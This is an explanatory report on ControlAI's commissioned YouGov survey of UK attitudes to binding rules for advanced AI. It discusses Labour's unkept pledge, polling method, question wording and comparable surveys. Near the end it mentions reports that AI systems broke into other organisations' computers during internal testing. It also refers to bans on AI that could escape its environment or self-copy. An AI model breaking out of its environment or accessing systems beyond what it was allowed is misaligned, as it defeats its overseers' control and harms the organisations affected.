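# ControlAI's YouGov polling on binding UK rules for advanced AI

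## ControlAI, Labour's promise and how a commissioned poll works

The campaign group ControlAI paid the polling company YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025 about rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. ControlAI reported majorities of 60% to 87% for measures ranging from safety tests to a ban on AI smarter than humans. It used the figures in a campaign to persuade MPs and peers that the public wanted binding regulation, meaning rules set in law and enforced by the state. The UK had no such law for advanced AI, although the governing Labour party had promised one the previous summer.

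### What ControlAI wants

ControlAI is a non-profit that exists to stop anyone from building superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than humans across most or all tasks. It believes such a system could cause human extinction. Andrea Miotti founded the group and is its chief executive. ControlAI says it began systematically briefing UK lawmakers in November 2024, so the survey came near the start of that campaign.

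Miotti's own account of ControlAI's first year or so of lobbying, signed Andrea (2026), puts the team at fewer than 15 people. About three of them worked on briefing UK politicians, and they started with no parliamentary contacts, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote that assessment, and they declare the conflict of interest. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among ControlAI's financial backers.

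ControlAI's strategy, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to first design policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process. In practice, ControlAI meets lawmakers one at a time and asks each to take a public position. A poll can help in these meetings because a backbencher hearing about superintelligence for the first time will probably want to know what voters think.

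Some of the policies are fairly conventional. In a brief for governments in general, ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that license developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. The rules would apply above set thresholds of computing power and general ability. The regulator would check a model before, during and after development, and would prohibit particular dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised self-copying.

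ControlAI goes further in its brief for the United States, where it would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, since that could lead to runaway progress outside human control. It would also require a robust safety case for any system with worrying capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, an idea that comes from industries like nuclear power. The developer has to show that the system is safe before going ahead, whereas under ordinary testing a government has to find a fault before it can object.

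The halt appears in the same US brief as a flat rule that AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. ControlAI wrote its *UK ASI Draft Bill* with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and commit the country to leading talks on an international agreement.

Someone can want AI companies to face licences and safety tests, much as drug companies do, without wanting to outlaw a whole class of product. Labour's promise was much closer to the licences and tests.

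### Labour's promise and the missing bill

*Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of Labour's 2024 manifesto, promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence promised a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, and the sentences before it were about a new office to help regulators approve things faster. The pledge does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

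Labour won the election in July 2024. That month's King's Speech, which set out the laws the government planned to pass, repeated the aim of placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, found no indication in the speech or its briefing notes of what the legislation would contain.

The best clues came from Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary. Before the election Kyle had talked of a statutory code, and PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes him on wanting a law that would make frontier AI labs release their safety data. In November 2024 he said he would legislate within the next year. According to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, a key purpose of the bill was to make an existing voluntary agreement legally binding. In November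 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to submit frontier models for government safety evaluations before deployment. The bill would therefore be binding regulation, but modest and far short of a ban.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the previous Conservative government launched in 2023, does the testing. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few weeks after the survey. AISI looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models and researches ways to prevent it. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* notes that the institute has no statutory regulatory powers, so its access to a model depends on the developer's cooperation.

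Ministers said they would put AISI "on a statutory footing". A statutory body exists by Act of Parliament, which makes it harder for a later minister to close or redirect, but it has only the powers that the Act gives it. In January 2025 the government replied to a report by the Commons science and technology committee. Its plan, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*, was to legislate to strengthen AISI's role in leading voluntary collaboration with developers. The government treated binding rules for the companies separately and said it would shortly publish a consultation on them. Ministers did agree with the committee that the country needed AI-specific legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

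The UK government's emphasis changed on 13 January 2025, when it published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), its response to an independent review by the technology adviser Matt Clifford. The response was mostly about data centres, computing power, data and skills. The commitment to consult on legislation remained, in one row of a long table, along with the intention to make AISI a statutory body. Its stated purpose was now first to give "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth", and then to protect people from the critical risks of the next generation of models.

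The prime minister was blunter in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025), saying that Britain would be "pro-growth and pro-innovation" on regulation and that "we will test and understand AI before we regulate it". He also praised AISI and promised to make the technology safe, so he was not repudiating the manifesto, but he put testing before regulation and gave no date for regulating.

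By then the bill was already late. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) reports that observers had expected it by the end of 2024. By March 2025 the law firm was writing that it might come that summer, "if at all". Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science and technology committee, suspected that ministers were trying to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation.

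YouGov began its fieldwork three days after Starmer's speech. ControlAI was therefore polling on a promise that the government had neither kept nor dropped, which made the timing very favourable for a campaign group.

### How YouGov makes a survey

YouGov runs its surveys online, using a panel of people who have signed up to answer questions. The British panel had more than two million registered adults when the Reuters Institute's *YouGov research methods* described it in 2021. Anyone can join, as YouGov's *Panel Members* explains, but YouGov chooses whom to invite to each survey. This restriction matters for a poll on a campaign issue because it stops supporters of a cause from passing round the link and swamping the result, as they could in an open poll on a website.

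Online pollsters set quotas to get a sample that resembles the country's population. The Food Standards Agency, which uses this method in its consumer surveys, describes it as dividing the population into groups, working out each group's share from a source such as the census, and collecting responses until each group has reached its share.

The sample never matches the population exactly, so the pollster then weights it. In the simplest case, each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If people under 25 make up 10% of adults but only 8% of respondents, each of them counts as 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 people, while members of groups with too many respondents count as a little less than one. According to the Reuters Institute, YouGov weights UK surveys by age, gender, social class, region and newspaper readership. It also weights by education,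 past votes and sometimes interest in politics. The target share for each group comes from the census, official population estimates, election results and large random surveys.

The result is still not a random sample. In a random sample every adult has a known chance of selection, and the margin of error for a share *p* among *n* respondents is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence. With 2,344 respondents and an even split, that is about two percentage points either way. YouGov's panel members have volunteered, so for its surveys the figure is only a rough guide. The method works if people who join panels think much like people of the same age, class, education and politics who don't. There is some doubt about this on a question about technology, because people who answer surveys online may be more at ease with computers than other people, and none of the usual weights would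 correct for that.

YouGov's main evidence that its method works is its election record, which *How we ensure our samples reflect the real world* cites. This is decent evidence, because election polls can be checked against the results. Those checks also show how large the errors can be. The British Polling Council, the pollsters' transparency body, has its members attach a standard warning to election polls that, on the historical record, there is a nine in ten chance that a party's true support lies within four points of the estimate. The January 2025 survey can't be checked in the same way, because there is no election result on banning superintelligence to compare it with. But a four-point error would still leave a reported 60% as a majority, so if the figures mislead, the questions are the more likely cause.

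### Who writes the questions, and what the pollster must publish

In a commissioned poll, the client pays, chooses the subject and usually helps to draft the questions. The pollster can object to the wording, and then runs the fieldwork and weights the responses. Full Fact (2010), a fact-checking organisation, asked the pollster Anthony Wells about the risk that clients will skew the answers. He said that very few want to; most are just not practised at writing fair questions, and the two sides can usually agree on a compromise. If they can't, the pollster can refuse the job. Wells argued that pollsters have good reason to refuse, because pressure groups bring in very little money compared with big corporate clients and are not worth a damaged reputation.

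This is a pollster defending pollsters, but the argument about incentives is sensible. It applies best to crude bias, and less to the choices a client makes before anyone discusses wording, such as which policies to ask about and whether to mention what they would cost. A questionnaire made up entirely of fair-looking questions can still give respondents only one side of an issue.

The remedy on offer is disclosure. YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, and the British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires any published report of a member's poll to name the client, the interview dates, the method, the population covered, the sample size and the percentages behind the conclusions. Within two working days of publication the pollster must also put further material on its website, or supply it on request:

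- the exact questions, in the order in which respondents saw them, with all the response options
- the full tables, with weighted and unweighted totals
- a description of the sampling and weighting

The Council has a further rule for private clients, probably the one that matters most for a campaign group. A client may keep a whole survey secret, but once it releases some of the results, those results fall under the disclosure rules. The pollster must then also release any other findings that bear on the same topics or cast doubt on the published results.

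The British Polling Council's rules give sceptical readers the means to check a poll, but they don't mean that anyone has approved its questions. The Council's *Making A Complaint* says that the Council does not police wording or methods, and that members may not present their membership as a mark of quality. Complaints about wording go to the Market Research Society, which has a code of conduct for its own members.

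### A hard word to poll on

One difficulty in checking these questions is the term "superintelligence", which survey respondents are more likely to see as "smarter-than-human AI". People who work on the subject disagree about how capable an AI must be to qualify. ControlAI itself has used more than one definition. Its Direct Institutional Plan defines superintelligence as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, while the rule in its US brief would cover any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, defines it as AI that is "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The House of Lords Library, which writes neutral briefings for peers, describes it as a hypothetical future AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks.

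These thresholds are far apart. An AI system somewhat better than a good professional at most office work might break the rule in the US brief without coming close to outthinking all of humanity combined. Two respondents who both tick "support" for a ban could therefore have very different systems in mind, including one that companies hope to sell soon.

Journalists blur the terms as well. Ahmed's (2026) *Fortune* column about ControlAI's campaign, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, begins with "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI at about the human level, and a paragraph later calls the same thing "superintelligence". A YouGov panellist with a few seconds for each question can hardly be expected to separate terms that a professional writing on the subject confuses.

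The way a survey question defines a term can also determine the answer. In March 2026 a parliamentary supporter of ControlAI proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that defined superintelligent AI as systems able to compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. That definition may be reasonable in a law about security threats, but it would make a survey question useless, because hardly anyone would favour systems described that way.

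Most people had not thought about any of this, as ControlAI itself says. Miotti's account of the campaign describes most of the public as "still in the dark" about the risks, and lgonza likewise finds little public recognition, when the campaign began, that superintelligent AI was even possible. This is awkward for a group that also cites public opinion. A survey can record how people react to a one- or two-sentence description of superintelligence, which lawmakers may well want to know, but it is weaker evidence of a view that people already held or would keep after hearing the other side.

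## The questions and results of the January 2025 survey

YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent the UK population aged 18 or over. Most of the published figures come from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), a short web page. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), an article in *TIME*, reported several of the same results and added one about trust in tech bosses.

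Neither account includes the questions. ControlAI gives only a short description of each measure and the share of respondents who supported it. YouGov's full tables do not seem to be online, so the exact wording, answer options and order of the questions are unknown. The shares who opposed each measure or answered "don't know" are also unknown, as are any differences by party or age. Readers could probably get the tables from YouGov under the British Polling Council's disclosure rules.

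The missing opposition figures matter most where support was lowest. If 60% support a ban, the other 40% might be 35% against and 5% unsure, which would mean the public was divided, or 10% against and 30% unsure, which would mean many people had no view yet. The difference would matter to an MP deciding whether to back a ban. It is also unclear whether "support" combines strong and mild support, as pollsters' headline figures often do.

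### The results

The descriptions in this table paraphrase the summaries by ControlAI and Perrigo. They are not YouGov's questions.

| Group | Measure | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and duties | Developers must prove that an AI system is safe before release | 87% |
| Institutions and duties | Advanced models must go through AISI testing | 82% |
| Institutions and duties | Companies are legally accountable for harms from AI | 82% |
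| Institutions and duties | Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| Institutions and duties | AISI becomes a regulator | 74% |
| Institutions and duties | A licensing system for AI | 71% |
| Prohibited capabilities | No AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Prohibited capabilities | No AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| Prohibited capabilities | No smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
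| Pace and trust | Stopping the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Pace and trust | Trust in tech chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation | 9% |

The margin of error is up to two points either way, so the order of the measures between 71% and 76% means little. The 27-point gap between the most and least popular measures is far too large to be due to chance.

The most popular measure puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. Even on this measure the two accounts differ, with ControlAI calling it a safety regime for AI development and Perrigo describing a law that requires developers to prove their systems are safe before release. A rule about development could stop a company from building a dangerous system in its own laboratory, but a rule about release would apply only when the company wanted to let customers use it. That difference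 is important to a group that fears losing control of a superintelligence, and we would need the wording of the question to know which rule respondents had in mind.

Mandatory testing would require developers to allow the tests they now let AISI run voluntarily. A bad result wouldn't stop anything unless someone had the power to act on it, which AISI would presumably gain as a regulator. Perrigo presents the 74% as support for a Labour pledge to put AISI into law and give it a regulator's powers. The pledge combines at least two ideas, since AISI could be put into law without gaining any power over companies. If YouGov's question also mentioned Labour, some people may have been reacting to the party.

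Legal accountability means that a company whose AI causes harm has to answer for it afterwards, perhaps by paying compensation. People can support this without having an opinion about superintelligence, since the same principle applies to faulty cars and toasters.

A computing cluster is a large group of specialised chips working together, and companies need very large ones to train the most powerful models. Monitoring the clusters would let a government see which companies could train such a model, but would not stop them from doing so. A licence is stricter, because a company needs permission first and can lose it. ControlAI does not say which activities the licence in the survey would have covered.

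The three prohibitions concern what an AI system can do. An AI's "environment" is the contained computer system its developer runs it on, so breaking out might mean copying itself to machines the developer does not control. ControlAI's term "recursive self-improvement" means that an AI makes itself more capable, then uses the added ability to do so again. Perrigo describes this as AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful, which is broader because a single round of improvement would count. The ban on smarter-than-human AI is the vaguest of the three, because neither account specifies which tasks the AI would have to beat people at, or by how much.

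ControlAI describes all of these as bans on AI that "could" do the prohibited act. A system able to escape would presumably break the rule even if it never tried, and a regulator would need a way to find out what a model can do before it does it. The published results don't show whether respondents considered this.

ControlAI also reports that respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred more oversight when they compared the "current unregulated approach" with a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". It gives no percentages, so the claim is worth little. If YouGov used those descriptions in the question, the question was also rather leading.

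### Safety checks and bans

Support is highest for requiring proof of safety before release (87%) and lowest for banning smarter-than-human AI (60%). Assuming every respondent answered both questions, at least 87 − 60 = 27% backed ControlAI's most popular measure without supporting the ban, its central aim. At least 87 + 60 − 100 = 47% supported both.

Respondents were not simply averse to prohibitions, since prohibiting AI that can escape got about as much support as making AISI a regulator, and slightly more than licensing. Perhaps an escaping AI sounds like an accident that nobody would want, whereas a very clever one might cure diseases. Licensing may sound like paperwork. These are guesses that can't be tested with the published figures.

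ControlAI could reply that requiring proof of safety for superintelligence would have much the same effect as banning it. Miotti told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems until it is known how to prove them safe. The group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, states that no method exists to contain or control such a system. If that is right, a law requiring proof would block superintelligence until such proof existed.

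The reasoning is sound, but respondents may not share its premise. Someone who expects AI companies to pass the test, as drug companies often do, can support the measure that 87% supported and still look forward to the product, so it would be a mistake to count that person as an opponent of superintelligence.

The 73% figure, which ControlAI puts first on its results page, has a similar problem. ControlAI describes it as support for "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping development altogether or only slowing it. Someone who would accept superintelligence after thirty years of careful work could agree with the 73% and still reject a ban. The 60% figure is a better measure of support for a ban because it is about whether anyone should build smarter-than-human AI at all. However, "smarter-than-human AI" is not an exact match for "superintelligence",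 since people use both terms loosely.

ControlAI also writes that people want to halt this development "particularly through" giving AISI a regulator's powers. The 73% and 74% figures seem to come from separate questions. They don't show that respondents saw AISI as the way to stop superintelligence, or that they preferred it to an international treaty or some other body.

### The October 2023 poll

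ControlAI had commissioned YouGov before, with fieldwork on 18 and 19 October 2023. Its write-up, ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), is more informative than the one for 2025, with some opposition figures, some party splits and an invitation to explore the full results. Several of the measures resemble those of January 2025:

| October 2023 | Share | January 2025 | Share |
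|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | Stop the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
| Prevent AI outright from acquiring superhuman abilities | 60% | Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| Tech companies liable for harms from their technology | 79% | Companies accountable for harms from AI | 82% |
| Companies must register large training runs | 74% | Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
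| Trust in tech chief executives on AI | 12% | Trust in tech chief executives on AI regulation | 9% |

No pair differs by more than three points. The first two rows are the most useful because the 2023 versions distinguish more clearly between slowing superhuman AI and prohibiting it. ControlAI describes the 60% as people who wanted policy to "not just delay but outright prevent" superhuman AI. About one respondent in seven accepted the goal of avoiding its rapid arrival but not that of preventing it outright, and the gap was almost the same in 2025. Support for an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI was also 60% in 2023.

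This is decent evidence that opinion had not moved much in fifteen months. It can't show more than that, because ControlAI's descriptions are no substitute for the actual questions, and a change in wording could hide a change in opinion. The other rows match less well. Liability for harms from a tech company's "technology" covers more than AI, and a company registers its own training runs, whereas monitoring a cluster implies that someone else is watching. The apparent fall in trust from 12% to 9% is too small to draw conclusions from, especially as ControlAI does not give the sample size for 2023.

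In 2023, 78% supported a global watchdog to regulate AI and only 8% opposed it. This is the 2023 figure ControlAI could most easily misuse in a comparison, and it has no counterpart in the published 2025 results. The 74% support for AISI as a regulator concerns a national body that already existed, so the four-point difference can't show whether enthusiasm for regulators had fallen.

The opposition figures from 2023 give some idea of what the missing 2025 figures might be. On registering large training runs, 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. On regulating the creation of AI models, rather than their deployment, the figures were 71%, 9% and 20%. Slowing the increase in AI capabilities was more contentious, with 57% in favour and 24% opposed. If the 2025 ban divided people roughly as the slowdown did, about a fifth of respondents opposed it and another fifth had no view. This is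 an estimate by analogy, and YouGov's tables could easily show it to be wrong.

Oddly, slowing down AI had no more support (57%) than preventing superhuman AI outright (60%), though it sounds like the milder policy. This may be because a slowdown would affect AI in general, including tools people already use, while the ban would affect only systems that didn't exist yet. The same difference may explain why the 73% for superintelligence in 2025 is so much higher than the 57%. Respondents seem to have been more willing to hold back superhuman systems than AI as a whole, which would fit ControlAI's case for narrow rules aimed at the most powerful models.

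ControlAI concluded from the 2023 poll that opinion on AI was not polarised by party, and its figures mostly support this. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanted to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, as did more than 70% of both Leave and Remain voters in the EU referendum. However, Labour voters were more likely than Conservatives to call AI an important issue for public policy (73% to 63%), and Leave voters were more likely than Remain voters to support a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI (69% to 60%). The write-up doesn't cover Reform UK, which won about one in seven votes at the 2024 election, so the finding can't be assumed to hold in 2025.

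People who did not vote in the referendum seem less supportive of the global watchdog. Support was 85% among Remain voters and 81% among Leave voters, but 78% overall. The overall figure can be lower than both only if support was lower among the remaining respondents, presumably non-voters and people too young to vote in 2016. The treaty figures suggest the same pattern. ControlAI nevertheless calls all respondents "voters". It also wrongly dates the referendum to 2017 and describes the 12% as people with "much or little trust" in tech chief executives, which can't be right because it counts "little to no trust" as the opposite answer. These errors are minor, but they are a reason to want the pollster's tables as well as the client's summary.

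ControlAI does not appear to have published another poll of the UK public since January 2025. In August 2026 its home page still featured the *TIME* story about that survey and showed no newer UK figures. On the same page, ControlAI defined superintelligent AI as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". If ControlAI uses that definition in a new survey, it will be asking about something more alarming than "smarter-than-human" AI, so a rise in support for a ban would be hard to interpret.

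## What the wording and other surveys say about the figures

Nobody seems to have published a criticism that names the January 2025 survey. The objections below come from arguments about other AI polls and from well-known weaknesses of surveys. Most concern wording, because sampling error is too small to be a serious problem.

The margin of error for the 60% figure on banning smarter-than-human AI is 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 2,344) = 0.0198, or 2.0 points either way. The same calculation gives 1.4 points for the 87% figure on proof of safety before release. Weighting widens both margins because counting some people more than others reduces the effective sample size.

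*UK Compass*, a report on a survey of 2,911 UK adults by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights in December 2025, shows how much weighting can widen the margin of error. The simple formula gives 1.8 points for a sample of that size, but the researchers report 2.7 after weighting. They had recruited extra ethnic minority respondents and voters in marginal seats, so their weights probably had more to correct than YouGov's did. Even if weighting widened the January margin by as much, it would be about three points, and support for the ban would still be at least 57%. The error would have to exceed ten points, five times the simple margin, for the ban to lack a majority.

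Chance can't explain the majorities, but the wording of the questions might explain a good deal. GovAI's research review *What does the public think about AI* warns that survey results about AI depend heavily on how the questions are framed.

### One-sided questions

Acquiescence bias is respondents' tendency to agree with a proposal regardless of its content. It would be a particular problem if YouGov presented each measure on its own and asked whether people supported it, as ControlAI's summary suggests. ControlAI wanted all of the measures, so a respondent who habitually agreed would have counted as a supporter every time.

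Another British survey shows signs of this habit. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports on polling by the research company Public First. Majorities of respondents backed a long list of new rules for AI, and 56% also agreed that the country should move cautiously before creating new laws. People can hold both views, but it is a little suspicious that they agreed so readily with each.

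People do not support every proposal about AI, though. When YouGov asked Britons about a tax on AI, 47% were in favour and 20% against. Dupont and colleagues found that 17% wanted to ban new AI research immediately, while 40% called that a bad idea. Both proposals would hurt AI companies, so neither a tendency to agree with pollsters nor dislike of the industry guarantees a majority.

Asking people to choose between two positions is a better test because they can't simply agree with a single statement. *UK Compass* used this format. One question offered a choice between trusting leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems. Government powers were chosen by 78% of respondents, including 44% who held that view strongly, while 10% chose trusting companies and 11% were unsure.

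Acquiescence can't easily explain that result. The researchers are not neutral, since much of the report advises campaigners on how to win support for regulation, and the word "risky" somewhat favours the government side. But to reverse a 68-point lead, a great many people would have to answer differently when given a fairer pair of statements.

Another problem is framing, meaning what a question mentions alongside the proposal. ControlAI summarises one comparison as being between an "unregulated approach" and a framework to prevent dangers. If YouGov used those words, they are a good example of this problem, because hardly anyone opposes preventing dangers. "Unregulated" is also inaccurate, because data protection and consumer law already apply to AI products. The pair in *UK Compass* is close to a fairer version of this comparison, because it describes the alternative to government powers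 as voluntary management by companies. A large majority still chose government powers.

A dispute about an American poll gives some idea of how much framing can matter. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans whether they supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. One version of the question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter in favour, but it mentioned no opponents. A commenter on an online forum objected that this would push people towards support and that a neutral question would present both sides.

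The research organisation Rethink Priorities tried something similar the same month with 2,444 US adults. Its question referred only to "some" technology leaders who had signed, and briefly gave others' opposing view. It found 51% support and 25% opposition. YouGov's different versions had found 58% to 61% support and 19% to 23% opposition.

The fairer wording may not explain the whole drop. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause. Rethink Priorities recorded 20% of people as neutral, some of whom might have leaned towards support without a middle option, and it recruited from a different online panel. Still, ten points is a reasonable guess at the most that this kind of rebalancing would lower support. Most of ControlAI's majorities would remain comfortable after a ten-point reduction, but support for the ban on AI that could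 repeatedly improve itself would fall to 53%, and support for the ban on smarter-than-human AI to 50%.

### Costs and trade-offs

ControlAI's summary mentions no drawbacks to any of the measures. Licensing would probably delay some useful products, and a ban on smarter-than-human AI would give up any good it might do. Respondents who aren't told about these drawbacks can support a rule without weighing them.

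Mentioning a vague cost makes little difference to support. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, surveyed 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". That is almost the same as ControlAI's 87%.

Parker works for the institute and argues for regulation, and the 89% figure again comes from asking people whether they agreed with a statement. However, only 38% agreed with another statement in the same survey, that keeping pace with other countries matters even if it means lighter rules. A tendency to agree with any statement should have raised that figure too, so it is probably not the main reason for the 89%.

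Support is lower, but still above half, when people are asked to weigh regulation against innovation. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 66% backed close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development and innovation. Opinium conducted the survey in April 2026 with 2,000 people aged 16 and over. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on an August 2026 survey, found that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

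*UK Compass* overstates when it presents all six of its forced choices as safety against economic opportunity, because the pair about government powers mentions no economic cost. The pair about copyright does mention one. Its first statement said AI companies' use of copyrighted work was necessary for British competitiveness, and its second said the companies should have to get creators' permission and pay them. Respondents chose the second by 70% to 17%. None of the six pairs was about superintelligence.

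Opinion is more divided when the question mentions a rival getting ahead. Dupont and colleagues asked people to choose between keeping the UK at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead. 39% chose the frontier and 43% chose responsible development. Fathom's *AI Governance*, a report on a US survey, describes a similar effect, with support for international coordination on human-level AI dropping sharply once the question made clear that the US would give up some control.

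The wording of the British question favoured the frontier option, though. The cautious option came with an explicit penalty, while the other promised the world's most powerful systems and mentioned no danger. ControlAI can also fairly reply that it wants an international agreement on superintelligence, so Britain would not simply stand aside while China built one. But the measures in the January survey were mostly things Britain could do alone. An MP voting on a British law has to consider what happens if no agreement follows, and the 43% is more informative about that than the 89%.

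### What respondents knew

A 2025/26 government survey by DSIT, the science and technology department, found that 97% of UK adults had heard of AI and 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months. But only 31% of the people polled by Dupont and colleagues in early 2024 were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work, and 40% had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence. Awareness had probably grown by the following January, but some respondents may still have first learned about superintelligence from the YouGov survey, within a minute of being asked whether to ban it.

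AISI is even less familiar. In *UK Compass*, 54% of respondents had no opinion of it, the highest share for any institution tested. Yet eleven months earlier, 74% of YouGov's respondents had said that AISI should become a regulator. They were most likely backing the idea of a regulator, whatever its name. Independent regulators were the most popular institutions in *UK Compass*, with a net favourability of plus 26, compared with minus 8 for AISI. The 74% is therefore decent evidence that people want a regulator, though it is weak evidence of confidence in AISI.

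When people know little about a subject, small changes in a question can produce very different answers. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities was not sure why, but pointed out that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. Both pollsters also asked, in very similar words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%.

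Rethink Priorities worries that questions like these can collect "pseudo-opinions", answers people form only when asked. That can happen in any survey, but it is especially likely when the questions are about a technology that does not exist yet.

ControlAI could reply that people can have a legitimate opinion about nuclear safety without understanding reactor physics. That is true, and the argument works well for testing and liability, where people can draw on what they know of other industries. It is less convincing for a ban, because people need some idea of what the banned thing would do in order to judge the ban.

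A better reply comes from an American survey in which the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave respondents background information, then arguments for and against each policy, before asking for their views. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five domestic proposals, which were under consideration in Congress.

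Support for AI regulation can remain after people hear the opposing arguments, at least in the US. None of the five proposals would ban superintelligence, so the result supports ControlAI's case for oversight much more than its case for prohibition. A British version of the survey that covered superintelligence would be more informative than another set of support-or-oppose questions.

### Support and votes

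People can support a rule without caring enough about it to let it decide their vote, and AI has not been very important to voters. In June 2026, the issues people most often named as important to the UK were the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%), according to the Office for National Statistics. If those issues decide votes, an MP could oppose a ban that 60% of constituents support and lose very few of their votes.

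How many people express fears about AI also depends a good deal on whether the question mentions it. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked about 1,500 British adults to name threats to humanity's existence in their own words. Climate change appeared in 58% of answers and nuclear war in 42%, while AI appeared in far fewer. The surveys were more than a year apart, but much of the difference is probably due to YouGov naming AI in its question.

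*UK Compass* reports that supporters of stronger AI laws are more likely to vote and more active in politics than people who prefer lighter regulation. In two of the groups most in favour of regulation, more than half had signed a petition in the past year and about a quarter had contacted their MP. However, those petitions could have been about any subject. The report also found that voters who had left Labour since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. This may only mean that people who are unhappy with a government tend to be unhappy about other things.

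*BSA 42* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a study of British political attitudes, found that support for AI regulation is about equally high on the left and the right. This helps a campaign that wants signatures from every party. It may also help keep the issue's salience low, because parties have little reason to fight an election over something their voters agree on.

Public attitudes to AI can change. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI's risks, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Growing worry won't necessarily affect how people vote, but the evidence from 2023 and 2024 that AI was a low priority for voters is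 starting to look dated.

### The same measures in other surveys

Other British surveys have covered measures similar to several of ControlAI's. In 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the public which rules should be in place to prevent such incidents. Among respondents, 64% chose legal liability for companies, 61% stricter government regulation of testing, 42% independent audits before deployment and 24% industry self-regulation.

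These add up to 191%, so respondents must have been able to choose several options, and they chose about two of the four on average. This helps explain why the figures are lower than ControlAI's. Someone who leaves a rule unticked may not object to it, and might well support it if asked about it separately. If anything, the news should have raised support.

The policy list used by Dupont and colleagues gave people a different way to avoid committing, by answering that a measure was unnecessary now but might be needed later. The figures below from that list count only people who wanted the measure immediately.

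| Measure | January 2025 survey | Similar measure elsewhere | Format of the other question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | 87% | 89%, Parker | Agreement, with a mild cost stated |
| Mandatory safety testing | 82% | 82%, Parker | Support for a single measure |
| Stricter rules on testing | 82% (AISI tests) | 61%, YouGov | Several choices from a list |
| Liability for harm | 82% | 70%, Dupont and colleagues | Now, later or a bad idea |
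| Liability for harm | 82% | 64%, YouGov | Several choices from a list |
| Monitoring of computing power | 76% | 63%, Dupont and colleagues | Now, later or a bad idea |

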